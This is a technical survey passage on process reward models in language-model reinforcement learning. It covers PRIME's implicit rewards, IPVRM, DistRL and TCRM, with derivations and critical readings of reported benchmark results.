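The implicit value at the prompt is zero for every problem because there are no response tokens to add up yet. The logistic function turns this zero into a predicted success probability of 0.5, so an implicit PRM, like DPO's log ratios, cannot represent how hard a prompt is.

The zero also limits how high the scores can go. By the identity, the exponential average over all of the reference model's responses to a prompt must be zero. If the reference model solves the prompt with probability $p$, it follows that the average score of its correct responses is at most

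$$\beta\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.5$, the limit is 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.509. Even for a problem the reference model solves once in a hundred attempts, the limit is only 0.23, or a probability of 0.557. Scores for wrong responses have no lower limit. An implicit PRM can therefore learn to score wrong answers very low on fresh responses from the reference model, but it can barely raise the scores of right ones. PRIME's policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the limit applies at the start of training and loosens as the policy moves away from that model.

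### Choosing among finished solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained their implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each. They then tested the PRMs by using them to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems. Three language models wrote these solutions, and each PRM ranked them by their lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were right, averaged over the nine combinations of language model and number of solutions.

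| Model that ranks the solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training, using its own log-probabilities | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd's method on the same data | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM trained with DPO | 50.4 |

The cross-entropy version, which PRIME uses, beat Math-Shepherd's method by only 0.6 points, but it needed few resources. When choosing among 64 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct one 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.0 percent for the untrained Llama model. But cross-entropy did best of the training losses when scores were added across solutions with the same answer.

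Training a model as an implicit PRM can also make it much worse at solving problems itself. Llama's accuracy on MATH fell from 45.2 to 28.6 percent after cross-entropy training and to 25.8 percent after DPO. KTO, one of the four losses tested, raised it to 46.6 percent but produced the worst PRM.

### PRIME step by step

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked solutions. Copies of the resulting model serve as the policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model. Each update has six steps.

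1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems.
2. A verifier grades them. A mathematics answer gets 1 or 0, and a program gets the fraction of tests it passes.
3. A filter keeps the prompts on which the policy's accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8. With four right-or-wrong grades, that means one, two or three right answers.
4. The implicit PRM and the reference model process each response, and their log ratio gives every token a reward.
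5. The implicit PRM trains on the same responses and grades.
6. The policy trains on a combination of the token rewards and the grades, with PPO's clipped update.

Step 5 uses the cross-entropy loss described in the first section, with the grade $R$ as the target for $\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big)$. The PRM scores each batch in step 4, before it is trained on that batch's grades. Recomputing the token rewards after the PRM's update made the PRM more accurate but left the policy's training rewards about the same.

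For response $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage in step 6 is

$$\hat A_t^i = \sum_{u=t}^{T_i}\big(r_\phi(s_u^i,y_u^i)-b_i\big) \;+\; R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

The first part credits each token with its own implicit reward and those of all later tokens. The second part is ordinary RLOO. Cui and colleagues compute the two parts separately because mixing the raw values can be numerically unstable. At the start of training, the implicit PRM and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero and the policy learns only from the verifier's grades.

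The constant $b_i$ is the average token reward in the other responses to the prompt. The formula subtracts it once for every remaining token, so unlike an ordinary baseline, the total subtracted depends on the response's final length. If the other responses average −0.001 per token, a response that is 200 tokens longer than another with the same final score gets 0.2 more credit at its first token. A positive average would penalize length instead. This incentive follows from the formula, but its size in real runs is unknown.

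### A frozen implicit PRM falls behind the policy

Cui and colleagues compared three versions of the implicit PRM. One started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained only during reinforcement learning. The other two started from EurusPRM, which the researchers had trained on about 500,000 responses from Llama and Qwen models. They updated one copy of EurusPRM during reinforcement learning and froze the other.

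PRIME tracked PRM accuracy by pairing right and wrong responses and checking whether the right one got the higher final score. The frozen PRM started with high accuracy but gradually lost it as the policy changed, while both updated PRMs became more accurate. The policies followed a similar pattern, with the updated EurusPRM producing a better policy than the frozen one.

The PRM without any earlier training produced the best policy. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the PRM and the policy from the same model reduces the mismatch between the PRM's training data and the responses the policy generates. EurusPRM, by contrast, was trained on other models' responses.

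The accuracy test covers only complete responses, which the verifier already grades. It shows that an updated PRM stays accurate as the policy changes, but not that it rewards the right tokens. The frozen run was also milder than the PRM-only runs that collapsed in earlier experiments, because the verifier still contributed to every response's reward.

### Results after 240 updates

The comparison covers five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The table gives the average of the seven scores after 240 updates.

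| Algorithm | Verifier only | Verifier and implicit PRM as reward |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |

In a further run, the implicit PRM replaced PPO's value head and supplied only a baseline. That run scored 36.6.

The reported gain of 4.1 points from adding PRIME to RLOO may be too large. The seven individual scores listed for RLOO without PRIME average 38.1, not 36.9, so either the average or one of the scores is a misprint. If the individual scores are right, PRIME added 2.9 points.

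PRIME with RLOO reached the final training reward of plain RLOO in 40 percent as many updates. The PRIME run averaged 43.9 after 592 updates, up from 28.8 before reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues stopped the plain RLOO run at 240 updates, so PRIME's gains after that point can't be compared with plain RLOO.

The implicit reward helped all four algorithms, which is better evidence for it than any single gap in the table. Small differences mean little because one extra right answer on AIME 2024, one of the seven benchmarks, raises the overall average by about half a point. Two such answers would account for the whole gap between PPO and the run that used the implicit PRM as a value model.

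### The reward and value runs differ by one number per response

Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better than value models in reinforcement learning for language models. They base this on four runs: REINFORCE, PPO with a value head, and two uses of the implicit PRM. With no discount and $\lambda = 1$, they define the two uses as

$$\hat A_t^{\text{value}} = R - v_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t^{\text{reward}} = R + \sum_{u=t}^{T} r_\phi(s_u,y_u)$$

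The following derivation is not in their paper, but it needs only these definitions. Each token reward is the change in $v_\phi$, so the sum on the right telescopes to the final score minus the score of the prefix:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{reward}} = R + r_\phi(x,y) - v_\phi(s_t) = \hat A_t^{\text{value}} + r_\phi(x,y)$$

The two advantages differ only by $r_\phi(x,y)$, the PRM's score for the whole response, which is the same for every token. Within a response, the difference between any two tokens' advantages is therefore the same in both uses.

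The prefix score $v_\phi(s_t)$ does not depend on the next token, so it acts as a baseline in both runs and does not change the expected gradient. On average, the value run therefore maximizes $R$, and the reward run maximizes $R + r_\phi(x,y)$. Apart from the effects of PPO's clipping, the comparison tests whether adding a learned outcome reward to the verifier's grade helps, not whether dense rewards assign credit better than a value model.

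An invented example shows why the extra score could help REINFORCE. Suppose the reference model succeeds from some prefix 45 percent of the time, and the implicit PRM gives right endings a final score of +0.02 and wrong ones −0.5. At $\beta = 0.05$, the identity gives the prefix a score of −0.02. The next token then gets these advantages:

| Outcome | REINFORCE | Implicit PRM as value | Implicit PRM as reward | True success probability as baseline |
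|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.45 |

Using the implicit PRM as a value model barely changes plain REINFORCE, with a score of 36.6 compared with 36.0. This run was a poor test of value models because the PRM's scores are on a log-odds scale, and the formula subtracts them from a grade between 0 and 1 without converting them. The scores also start from zero on every prompt and average zero or less over the reference model's responses, whereas a useful baseline here would be 0.45.

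As a reward, the implicit PRM penalizes wrong responses, which plain REINFORCE ignores, and this may explain some of the gain from 36.0 to 37.8. RLOO already penalizes wrong responses, so its gain needs another explanation. The implicit reward also makes updates larger, separates responses that got the same grade, and in the RLOO version adds the length term described above. A run that gave every token the whole-response score would show whether token-level rewards matter.

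### What the extra score rewards

The average of the extra score over the policy's responses has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi\big)$$

The policy raises the log-ratio reward by moving away from the reference model and towards the implicit PRM. The usual drift penalty would discourage moving away from the reference model, but Cui and colleagues set it to zero. The reward also pulls the policy towards a model that may be poor at solving problems, as Yuan and colleagues' implicit PRMs were after cross-entropy training. PRIME's implicit PRM may deteriorate less because it gets frequent small updates on the policy's own responses, and the verifier's grade penalises any move that lowers accuracy.

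Cui and colleagues also tried the latest policy as the reference model and got similar training rewards. In that version, the first term has no gradient at the start of each update, so only the pull towards the implicit PRM remains.

### How the critic was prepared

Cui and colleagues describe PPO's critic only as a value model with a linear head. They do not report how they initialized it or whether they pretrained it, though pretraining the critic made a large difference in ByteDance's experiments.

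In PRIME's comparison, PPO scored 35.8 and REINFORCE, which subtracts no baseline, scored 36.0. Even a critic that had learned only which problems are easy should have reduced the gradient noise somewhat. The prompt filter limits that benefit because it removes problems that the policy solves in all or none of four attempts. The evaluation could also have missed a modest improvement, since each method was run only once and the AIME score moves in steps of 3.3 points.

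Cui and colleagues call the critic redundant because PPO with PRIME scored 39.4, while RLOO with PRIME scored 41.0. But RLOO has its own baseline. PPO with PRIME beat REINFORCE with PRIME, which has no baseline, by 1.6 points, though about one point of that gap comes from two AIME problems. These results support adding the implicit reward to the verifier's grade. They provide little evidence about a well-prepared value head, and none about one used at a lower $\lambda$, where its estimates would assign credit to individual tokens.

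Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, ran a cleaner comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They fitted a simple critic to the policy's hidden states and used its predictions in two ways. One version subtracted the predicted value from the final grade as a baseline. The other credited each segment of a response with the change in predicted value. Across 24 random seeds, with equal numbers of generated tokens, the baseline version finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO. The segment-credit version finished 0.4 points behind, which was within the margin of error. Fitting the critic lengthened training by almost a quarter, and with equal training time both versions trailed GRPO slightly.

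In that experiment, value estimates worked at least as well when used in a baseline as when used for step-by-step credit. The spread across seeds also suggests that the gap between two single runs varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 points. PRIME used a different model and different test problems, but gaps of that size between its single runs may also be due to chance.

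### Later comparisons

Other groups have since used PRIME as a baseline, usually finding a small gain over outcome rewards. In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PRIME and GRPO for 432 updates each and tested them on the same kinds of mathematics and programming problems. PRIME averaged 33.4 and GRPO 32.3. PRIME was 5.8 points better on MATH and 3.6 points better on AMC, but slightly worse on olympiad problems and both programming benchmarks.

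Wu and colleagues report that their own method needed 29 percent of GRPO's GPU hours and 15 percent of PRIME's to match each method's accuracy. These figures imply that PRIME needed about twice as much GPU time as GRPO, or more, to achieve its gain. PRIME generates no extra responses, but it has to run and train a second language model.

The PRIME policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, also collapsed in their experiments. Cui and colleagues saw something similar when they applied PRIME to base models without fine-tuning them first. Accuracy rose quickly, then leveled off after about 50 updates. They attribute the plateau to less varied responses.

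Wu and colleagues criticize PRIME for comparing token rewards from all positions in one group. The length-dependent term in PRIME's advantage is one consequence of this grouping. In a test that kept the grouping but took the log ratio from the policy itself, accuracy fell from 0.356 at update 120 to 0.114 at update 160. That run had no separately trained PRM, so it doesn't show that the grouping alone would cause PRIME to collapse.

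*Algorithm Baselines*, the results page of the open-source training library verl, lists GSM8K scores of 58.7 for PRIME and 56.7 for PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This gap is about one standard error, and about as large as the difference in PRIME's own REINFORCE runs.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports results for PRIME on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must find a suitable product. PRIME scored 81.5, against 80.1 for GRPO and 77.4 for RLOO, with standard deviations or errors of 1 to 2 points. The paper describes PRIME as applicable only to right-or-wrong outcomes, but PRIME's cross-entropy loss accepts any grade between 0 and 1, and Cui and colleagues graded programs by the fraction of tests they passed.

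RLOO also did better than a critic with other learned rewards. *rePIRL* (2026) learns process rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behavior. RLOO gave the best overall results with those rewards, while PPO improved little despite the overhead of its critic.

The implicit reward seems to need an outcome reward alongside it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) applies PRIME to conversations about mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. PRIME converged there only when the advantage also included the outcome reward, weighted equally with the implicit reward. This is consistent with the implicit reward pulling the policy towards the implicit PRM's own distribution. Without the outcome reward, nothing would stop the policy from copying a model that ranks responses well but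 writes them badly.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a log-ratio reward changes the probabilities of individual tokens in a useful direction. They removed the part of each update that reweighting whole responses could produce and compared the rest with an independent estimate of the gradient of accuracy. A reward based on sampled continuations had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with that estimate, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A log ratio in PRIME's style had a similarity of −0.01, about the same as randomly shuffled rewards. The numerator in this test was the policy itself, not a model trained on outcomes, so the result is stronger evidence against untrained log ratios than against PRIME. Close alignment also didn't ensure good training. When the reward from sampled continuations was given a large weight, it stayed closely aligned with the estimate while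 the policy's accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent.

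## Reward models trained to predict success from every prefix: IPVRM and TCRM

An implicit PRM learns from the score of a complete response, but PRIME and similar methods use its scores for single tokens. Two reward models from 2026, IPVRM and TCRM, remove this mismatch by training the score of every prefix to predict the outcome. PPO's value head already learns this way, so both models are close to being critics.

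### Equal totals give equal losses

Suppose two implicit PRMs score the wrong solution from the four-step example. The token rewards within each step add up to these invented numbers:

| Step | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, correct expansion | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2, sign error | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3, false check | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4, wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |

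The loss depends only on the total, so training on this response cannot favor the first model, which penalizes the sign error, over the second, which penalizes every step equally.

The two models do score other responses differently. A prefix's score is an exponential average of the final scores of the reference model's continuations. After step 2 it is −0.4 in the first model and −0.2 in the second, so the second model must give those continuations higher scores overall. Grades for many continuations of step 2 would show which model is right, but a training set rarely contains more than one continuation. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* warns that the token scores may then reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

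An ordinary reward model gets even less training signal for partial responses, because its loss uses only the output at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven such models on pairs of responses. The models scored the preferred response higher 84 to 94 percent of the time when given complete responses, but 48 to 60 percent of the time when given only the first half of each response.

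The remedy of training every prefix on the outcome predates both IPVRM and TCRM. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) used a solution's final grade as the target for each of its steps.

### IPVRM: a log ratio trained at every prefix

The Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), which *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* introduces, keeps the log ratio but changes its training target. After $t$ tokens, the prefix has this score:

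$$\bar v_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

Dividing by $t$ keeps long prefixes from getting extreme scores merely because they contain more tokens. The loss compares every prefix with the final grade $R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[R\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)+(1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t+m)\big)\Big]$$

The margin $m$ pushes scores above $m$ in correct responses and below $-m$ in wrong ones. The researchers set $\beta = 10$ and $m = 5$. A wrong response lowers the scores of all its prefixes, including the correct expansion in step 1, but successful responses that begin the same way raise its score again.

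The scores are not probabilities, because the training set contains one right and one wrong response for each prompt, whatever the true success rate, and the margin stretches the scores further. The limit on PRIME's scores for right responses, divided by the response length, also applies here. If the reference model solves a problem half the time with 100-token responses, the average score of its right responses can be at most about 0.07, far below the margin of 5.

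The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench. Q-RM is an explicit token-level reward model trained on preference pairs.

| Starting model | DPO | Implicit PRM | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |

IPVRM led on all four models, but its lead over the implicit PRM shrank from 13.7 points on the smallest Qwen model to 3.4 on the largest. The margin contributed little to the 13.7-point lead, since IPVRM still scored 37.0 without it. The gap was smaller when the reward models were used to choose among finished solutions. On Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM picked a correct one 28.1 percent of the time, compared with 25.1 percent for the implicit PRM, and the two were level on Qwen3-8B.

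Finding errors and choosing solutions also benefit from weighting different parts of the response in the loss. Giving early prefixes more weight raised F1 on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered the accuracy of chosen MATH solutions from 45.2 to 43.1 percent. Giving late prefixes more weight lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5 percent.

### What a token's credit contains

For reinforcement learning, IPVRM credits a token with the change in the summed log ratio, before the division by length. The sum after $t$ tokens is $t\,\bar v_t$, so token $t$ receives

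$$t\,\bar v_t-(t-1)\,\bar v_{t-1} = \bar v_{t-1} + t\,(\bar v_t-\bar v_{t-1})$$

This rearrangement is not in the paper, but it shows that a token's credit depends on more than the change in prefix score. A filler token that leaves the score unchanged at +1 or −1 earns that score as credit. The credit also multiplies changes in the score by the token's position, so if token 200 lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.99, its total credit is −1. The first term resembles giving a success estimate as a reward at every step, which can count the same future success repeatedly. IPVRM normalizes the credits within each prompt's group of responses, which removes the average level but not the differences between responses.

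The researchers tested this credit on 2,500 candidate tokens by completing the response once after each. Its correlation with success was only 0.02. The value of the whole prefix was more informative, ranking a successful branch above a failed one 64 percent of the time. Any token-level signal would be hard to detect in this test, because a single token seldom changes the chance of success much and one continuation gives a very noisy estimate of that chance. Still, the test provides no evidence that the credits identify good tokens.

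### Updating tokens the policy did not sample

A log ratio scores every possible next token at once, because both language models already output a probability for each one, whereas a value head needs a separate pass per token. *Distribution-level reinforcement learning* (DistRL), from the same paper, uses these scores to update the policy on likely tokens it did not choose.

The sampled token gets the usual GRPO advantage plus a GAE sum of IPVRM's credits. DistRL then adds a second objective with a weight of 0.1. Apart from PPO's clipping, this objective at each position is

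$$\sum_{a\in\mathcal{C}}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the tokens to which it gave a probability of at least 0.1. With Qwen3-0.6B, $\mathcal{C}$ had 1.33 tokens on average, so at most positions there was probably no alternative to update.

If $\mathcal{C}$ contained the whole vocabulary, the gradient at the start of the update would be $-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$. DistRL therefore moves the policy's next-token probabilities towards the reward model's. PRIME's reward has a similar effect through sampled tokens. DistRL added under 1 GB to peak memory and did not lengthen training steps.

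The policies' average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 28.7 |
| GRPO, verifier only | 14.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 33.5 |
| GRPO with DPO rewards | 14.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 34.3 |
| GRPO with implicit PRM | 13.3 | 4.5 | | |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 36.3 |
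| DistRL with DPO rewards | 14.1 | 4.7 | | |
| DistRL with implicit PRM | 14.7 | 4.7 | | |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 37.7 |

IPVRM gave the best result on every model, though the differences on the two Llama models are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers argue that distribution-level updates work best with reliable prefix values. Their results on Qwen3-0.6B do not show this, because DistRL added 1.4 points with the implicit PRM and only 0.4 with IPVRM.

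Part of IPVRM's lead comes from how the researchers retrained it during reinforcement learning. When they trained it on the policy's latest responses without corrections, its accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen IPVRM. Two corrections fixed this. One adds the log-odds of the group's success rate to the prefix score inside the loss, to account for the problem's difficulty, which a log ratio leaves out. The other gives the rarer outcome more weight, so if three of four responses succeed, the one failure counts as much as the three successes together.

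On Qwen3-0.6B with DistRL, the implicit PRM scored 14.7, and IPVRM scored 15.4 without the corrections and 16.7 with them. The corrections thus account for 1.3 points of IPVRM's 2.0-point gain over the implicit PRM, which was run without them.

### TCRM: two losses borrowed from value learning

Nikulkov's method, *temporally coherent reward modeling* (TCRM), starts from an ordinary reward model with a scalar output. Write $u_t$ for the output after token $t$. The usual Bradley–Terry loss trains the final output $u_T$ on preference pairs, and TCRM adds two losses for the earlier outputs:

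$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}}=\sum_{t<T}\big(u_t-\mathrm{sg}[u_T]\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{t<T}\big(u_t-\mathrm{sg}[u_{t+1}]\big)^2$$

The *stop-gradient* $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as a constant, so the loss changes the earlier output and leaves the target alone.

The lookahead loss has the form of Monte Carlo value learning, in which the model predicts the final result from every prefix, as a value head is trained to do at λ = 1. The smoothness loss has the form of *temporal-difference* learning, which moves each prediction towards the next one, as in training a value head at λ = 0. Nikulkov proves that the ideal solution to either loss is the expected final score given the prefix. Without the stop-gradient, the smoothness loss would also pull each output towards the one before it, and the solution would no longer be that expectation.

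TCRM trains its earlier outputs to predict its own final score rather than the annotator's choice. If it overrates a kind of response at the end, it also trains the earlier outputs to predict that inflated score.

Nikulkov trained the models on Skywork, a set of 80,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred response higher, given either the complete responses or only their first halves.

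| Model | Ordinary, complete | Ordinary, half | Implicit PRM, complete | Implicit PRM, half | TCRM, complete | TCRM, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 83.0% | 77.8% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 82.6% | 78.3% | 93.6% | 88.9% |

TCRM matches the ordinary reward model on complete responses, while the implicit PRM, trained here with the DPO loss, is 6 to 11 points worse. On half responses, the implicit PRM is better for the two smaller models in the table, and TCRM is better for the largest. Among the other models Nikulkov tested, TCRM was also better for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it matched the implicit PRM for Qwen3-4B.

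The added losses must have small weights. With the lookahead loss alone on Llama-3.1-8B, a weight of 0.01 raised accuracy on half responses from 53.4 to 77.9 percent without hurting accuracy on complete responses. A weight of 1 lowered accuracy on complete responses from 92.6 to 72.8 percent. Nikulkov says that removing the stop-gradient makes this decline faster, but in the printed results accuracy falls less without it, to 83.8 percent at the same weight. The labels on the two sets of results may have been swapped.

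TCRM's outputs only approximate the expected final score. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so these predictions were too low. The score also often jumps sharply at the last token, because until then the response could continue with a mistake.

For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained TCRM on the mathematics data that Yuan and colleagues used for their implicit PRMs, also starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

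| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| TCRM | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Most of TCRM's 1.7-point lead comes from OlympiadBench. The PRM trained on step labels scores much higher, and its size explains little of the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter version scores 73.5. Training data also mattered, as a TCRM trained on Skywork's general preference pairs scored only 23.7.

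### The reward model as PPO's critic

Since TCRM predicts its own final score from any prefix, it can supply both the reward and the value estimates in PPO. Nikulkov tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three ways: fine-tuning a separate copy of TCRM as the value model, using a frozen TCRM for both roles, and training a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) on top of the frozen model. The penalty for drift was a separate loss, not part of the reward, so the value model had to predict only the reward model's score.

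| | Ordinary PPO | TCRM with LoRA | Frozen TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak GPU memory | 75.1 GB | 54.9 GB | 54.8 GB |
| Time per training step | 66.4 s | 67.7 s | 54.1 s |

The frozen version used 27 percent less memory and took 19 percent less time per step. Its policy's responses scored comparably to ordinary PPO's under a different reward model, and the policy drifted 26 percent less from its starting point. In the best direct comparison of quality, which used the LoRA version, a judge model rated that version's response better on 33.7 percent of 1,000 prompts and ordinary PPO's better on 34.3 percent. The rest were ties or inconsistent verdicts.

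These runs used λ = 1, where outdated value estimates only add noise, so the frozen model's success is less surprising. The responses were also short (at most 1,024 tokens), and Nikulkov reports no critic-free run, so it's unclear how much any value model helped.

A value model initialized from TCRM gave useful estimates from the first update, while one initialized from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 updates to catch up. Freezing the policy for the first 25 updates to give the value model time to learn made the final policy worse, because those updates used up part of the single pass through the data. VC-PPO avoids this problem by pretraining the value model before reinforcement learning begins.

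### Why implicit PRMs score 25 in one paper and 43 in another

The implicit PRM scores 25.4 in the IPVRM comparison on Qwen3-0.6B and 43.2 in Nikulkov's. Jia and colleagues, whose own PRM learns to judge step correctness from final answers, also tested implicit PRMs and got scores between the two. All the results in this table use the cross-entropy loss:

| Experiment | Starting model | Source of training responses | F1 |
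|---|---|---|---|
| IPVRM | Qwen3-0.6B | the model itself, after fine-tuning | 25.4 |
| IPVRM | Qwen3-8B | the model itself, after fine-tuning | 42.2 |
| Jia and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Math-Shepherd | 30.9 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Math-Shepherd | 32.5 |
| Nikulkov | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yuan and colleagues' data | 42.8 |

Model size accounts for much of the difference. With the same method and sources of problems, moving from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B added 16.8 points. Other factors also matter, since the 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions scored about 10 points lower than the two 8-billion-parameter models.

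The format of the solutions probably matters as well. The training responses in the IPVRM experiments divide the reasoning into labeled actions such as "assess", "advance" and "verify", while the solutions in *ProcessBench* use ordinary paragraphs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected these solutions from twelve language models and had one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redraw the paragraph breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. An implicit PRM that has learned features of the labeled format may not recognize errors in ordinary paragraphs.

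The papers also turn token rewards into step scores differently. Yuan and colleagues' code adds up the log ratio from the start of the response to the end of the step, while the main IPVRM results add up only the tokens within the step. On Qwen3-0.6B, switching to the within-step sum raised the implicit PRM from 23.8 to 25.4, DPO from 23.2 to 27.8 and IPVRM from 32.1 to 39.1. IPVRM's best result therefore comes from scoring the step alone, although its loss trains scores for whole prefixes. Nikulkov used the GSM8K part of ProcessBench to pick the best of several rules and a threshold for each model.

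TCRM's score of 44.9 against IPVRM's 39.1 is therefore not evidence that TCRM is better. At about 8 billion parameters, IPVRM scored 45.6, and each method outscored the best implicit PRM in its own comparison by only 2 to 3 points.

### Predicting success misses some errors

Even a perfect predictor of success would make mistakes on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers, and the experts found errors in 3.5 percent of them on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. A success predictor would give these finished solutions the highest score. It could catch the error only if the chance of success dropped when the error appeared.

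Jia and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can learn to locate errors from whole-solution labels if those labels mark whether the reasoning is sound. Their method scored 40.2 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when the labels marked whether the answer was right. It scored 64.3 with Qwen3-4B when the labels, derived from PRM800K, marked whether the solution contained any error. That was close to the score of a PRM trained on the individual step labels. The starting model and the solutions also differed, which may explain much of the gain. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the sound solutions with flawed ones still labeled as sound, the score fell only to 62.0.

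Another approach combines the two kinds of label. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM to estimate the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning after step $t$ has no unresolved error. For each step, the model predicts the probability $b_t$ of breaking sound reasoning and the probability $f_t$ of fixing unsound reasoning:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-p_{t-1})f_t$$

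If the reasoning has been sound so far ($p_{t-1} = 1$) and the next step has $b_t = 0.9$, $p_t$ drops to 0.1. If the step after that has $b_{t+1} = 0$ and $f_{t+1} = 0.8$, $p_{t+1}$ recovers to 0.82. Step labels train $p_t$ wherever they exist, and outcome labels train its final value, so a right answer no longer implies that every step was sound. Gan and colleagues trained on a fifth of PRM800K's step-labeled solutions together with outcome labels. They report average gains over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM of 5.6 percent in beam search, which keeps the best partial solutions at each step, and 2.1 percent in reinforcement learning.

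### What still separates a reward model from a critic

Lambert says an outcome reward model predicts whether an answer ends up correct, and a value function predicts how much reward remains. These predictions are the same when there is a single reward at the end. The two models then differ only in whose continuations they have learned to predict, how often training updates them, and how the policy update uses their output.

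| | PPO critic | IPVRM | Frozen TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose continuations | the current policy's | at first the fine-tuned model's, then the policy's | those in the preference data |
| When it learns | with every batch | before and during reinforcement learning | only before |
| How PPO or GRPO uses prefix scores | subtracts them as a baseline | adds their changes to the advantage | subtracts them as a baseline |

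As the policy improves, a frozen reward model underrates prefixes from which the policy now succeeds. Retraining helps only if it is stable, and IPVRM's retraining was unstable without its two corrections.

In Nikulkov's runs, the frozen TCRM's prefix scores serve as a baseline, so errors in them only add noise. The policy can still exploit errors in the final score, which is its reward. IPVRM keeps the verifier's grade as the outcome reward, but errors in its prefix scores can give tokens the wrong credit. Neither paper reports using IPVRM's scores only as a baseline, or changes in TCRM's scores as token rewards.

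## Token credit from log ratios without a trained reward model

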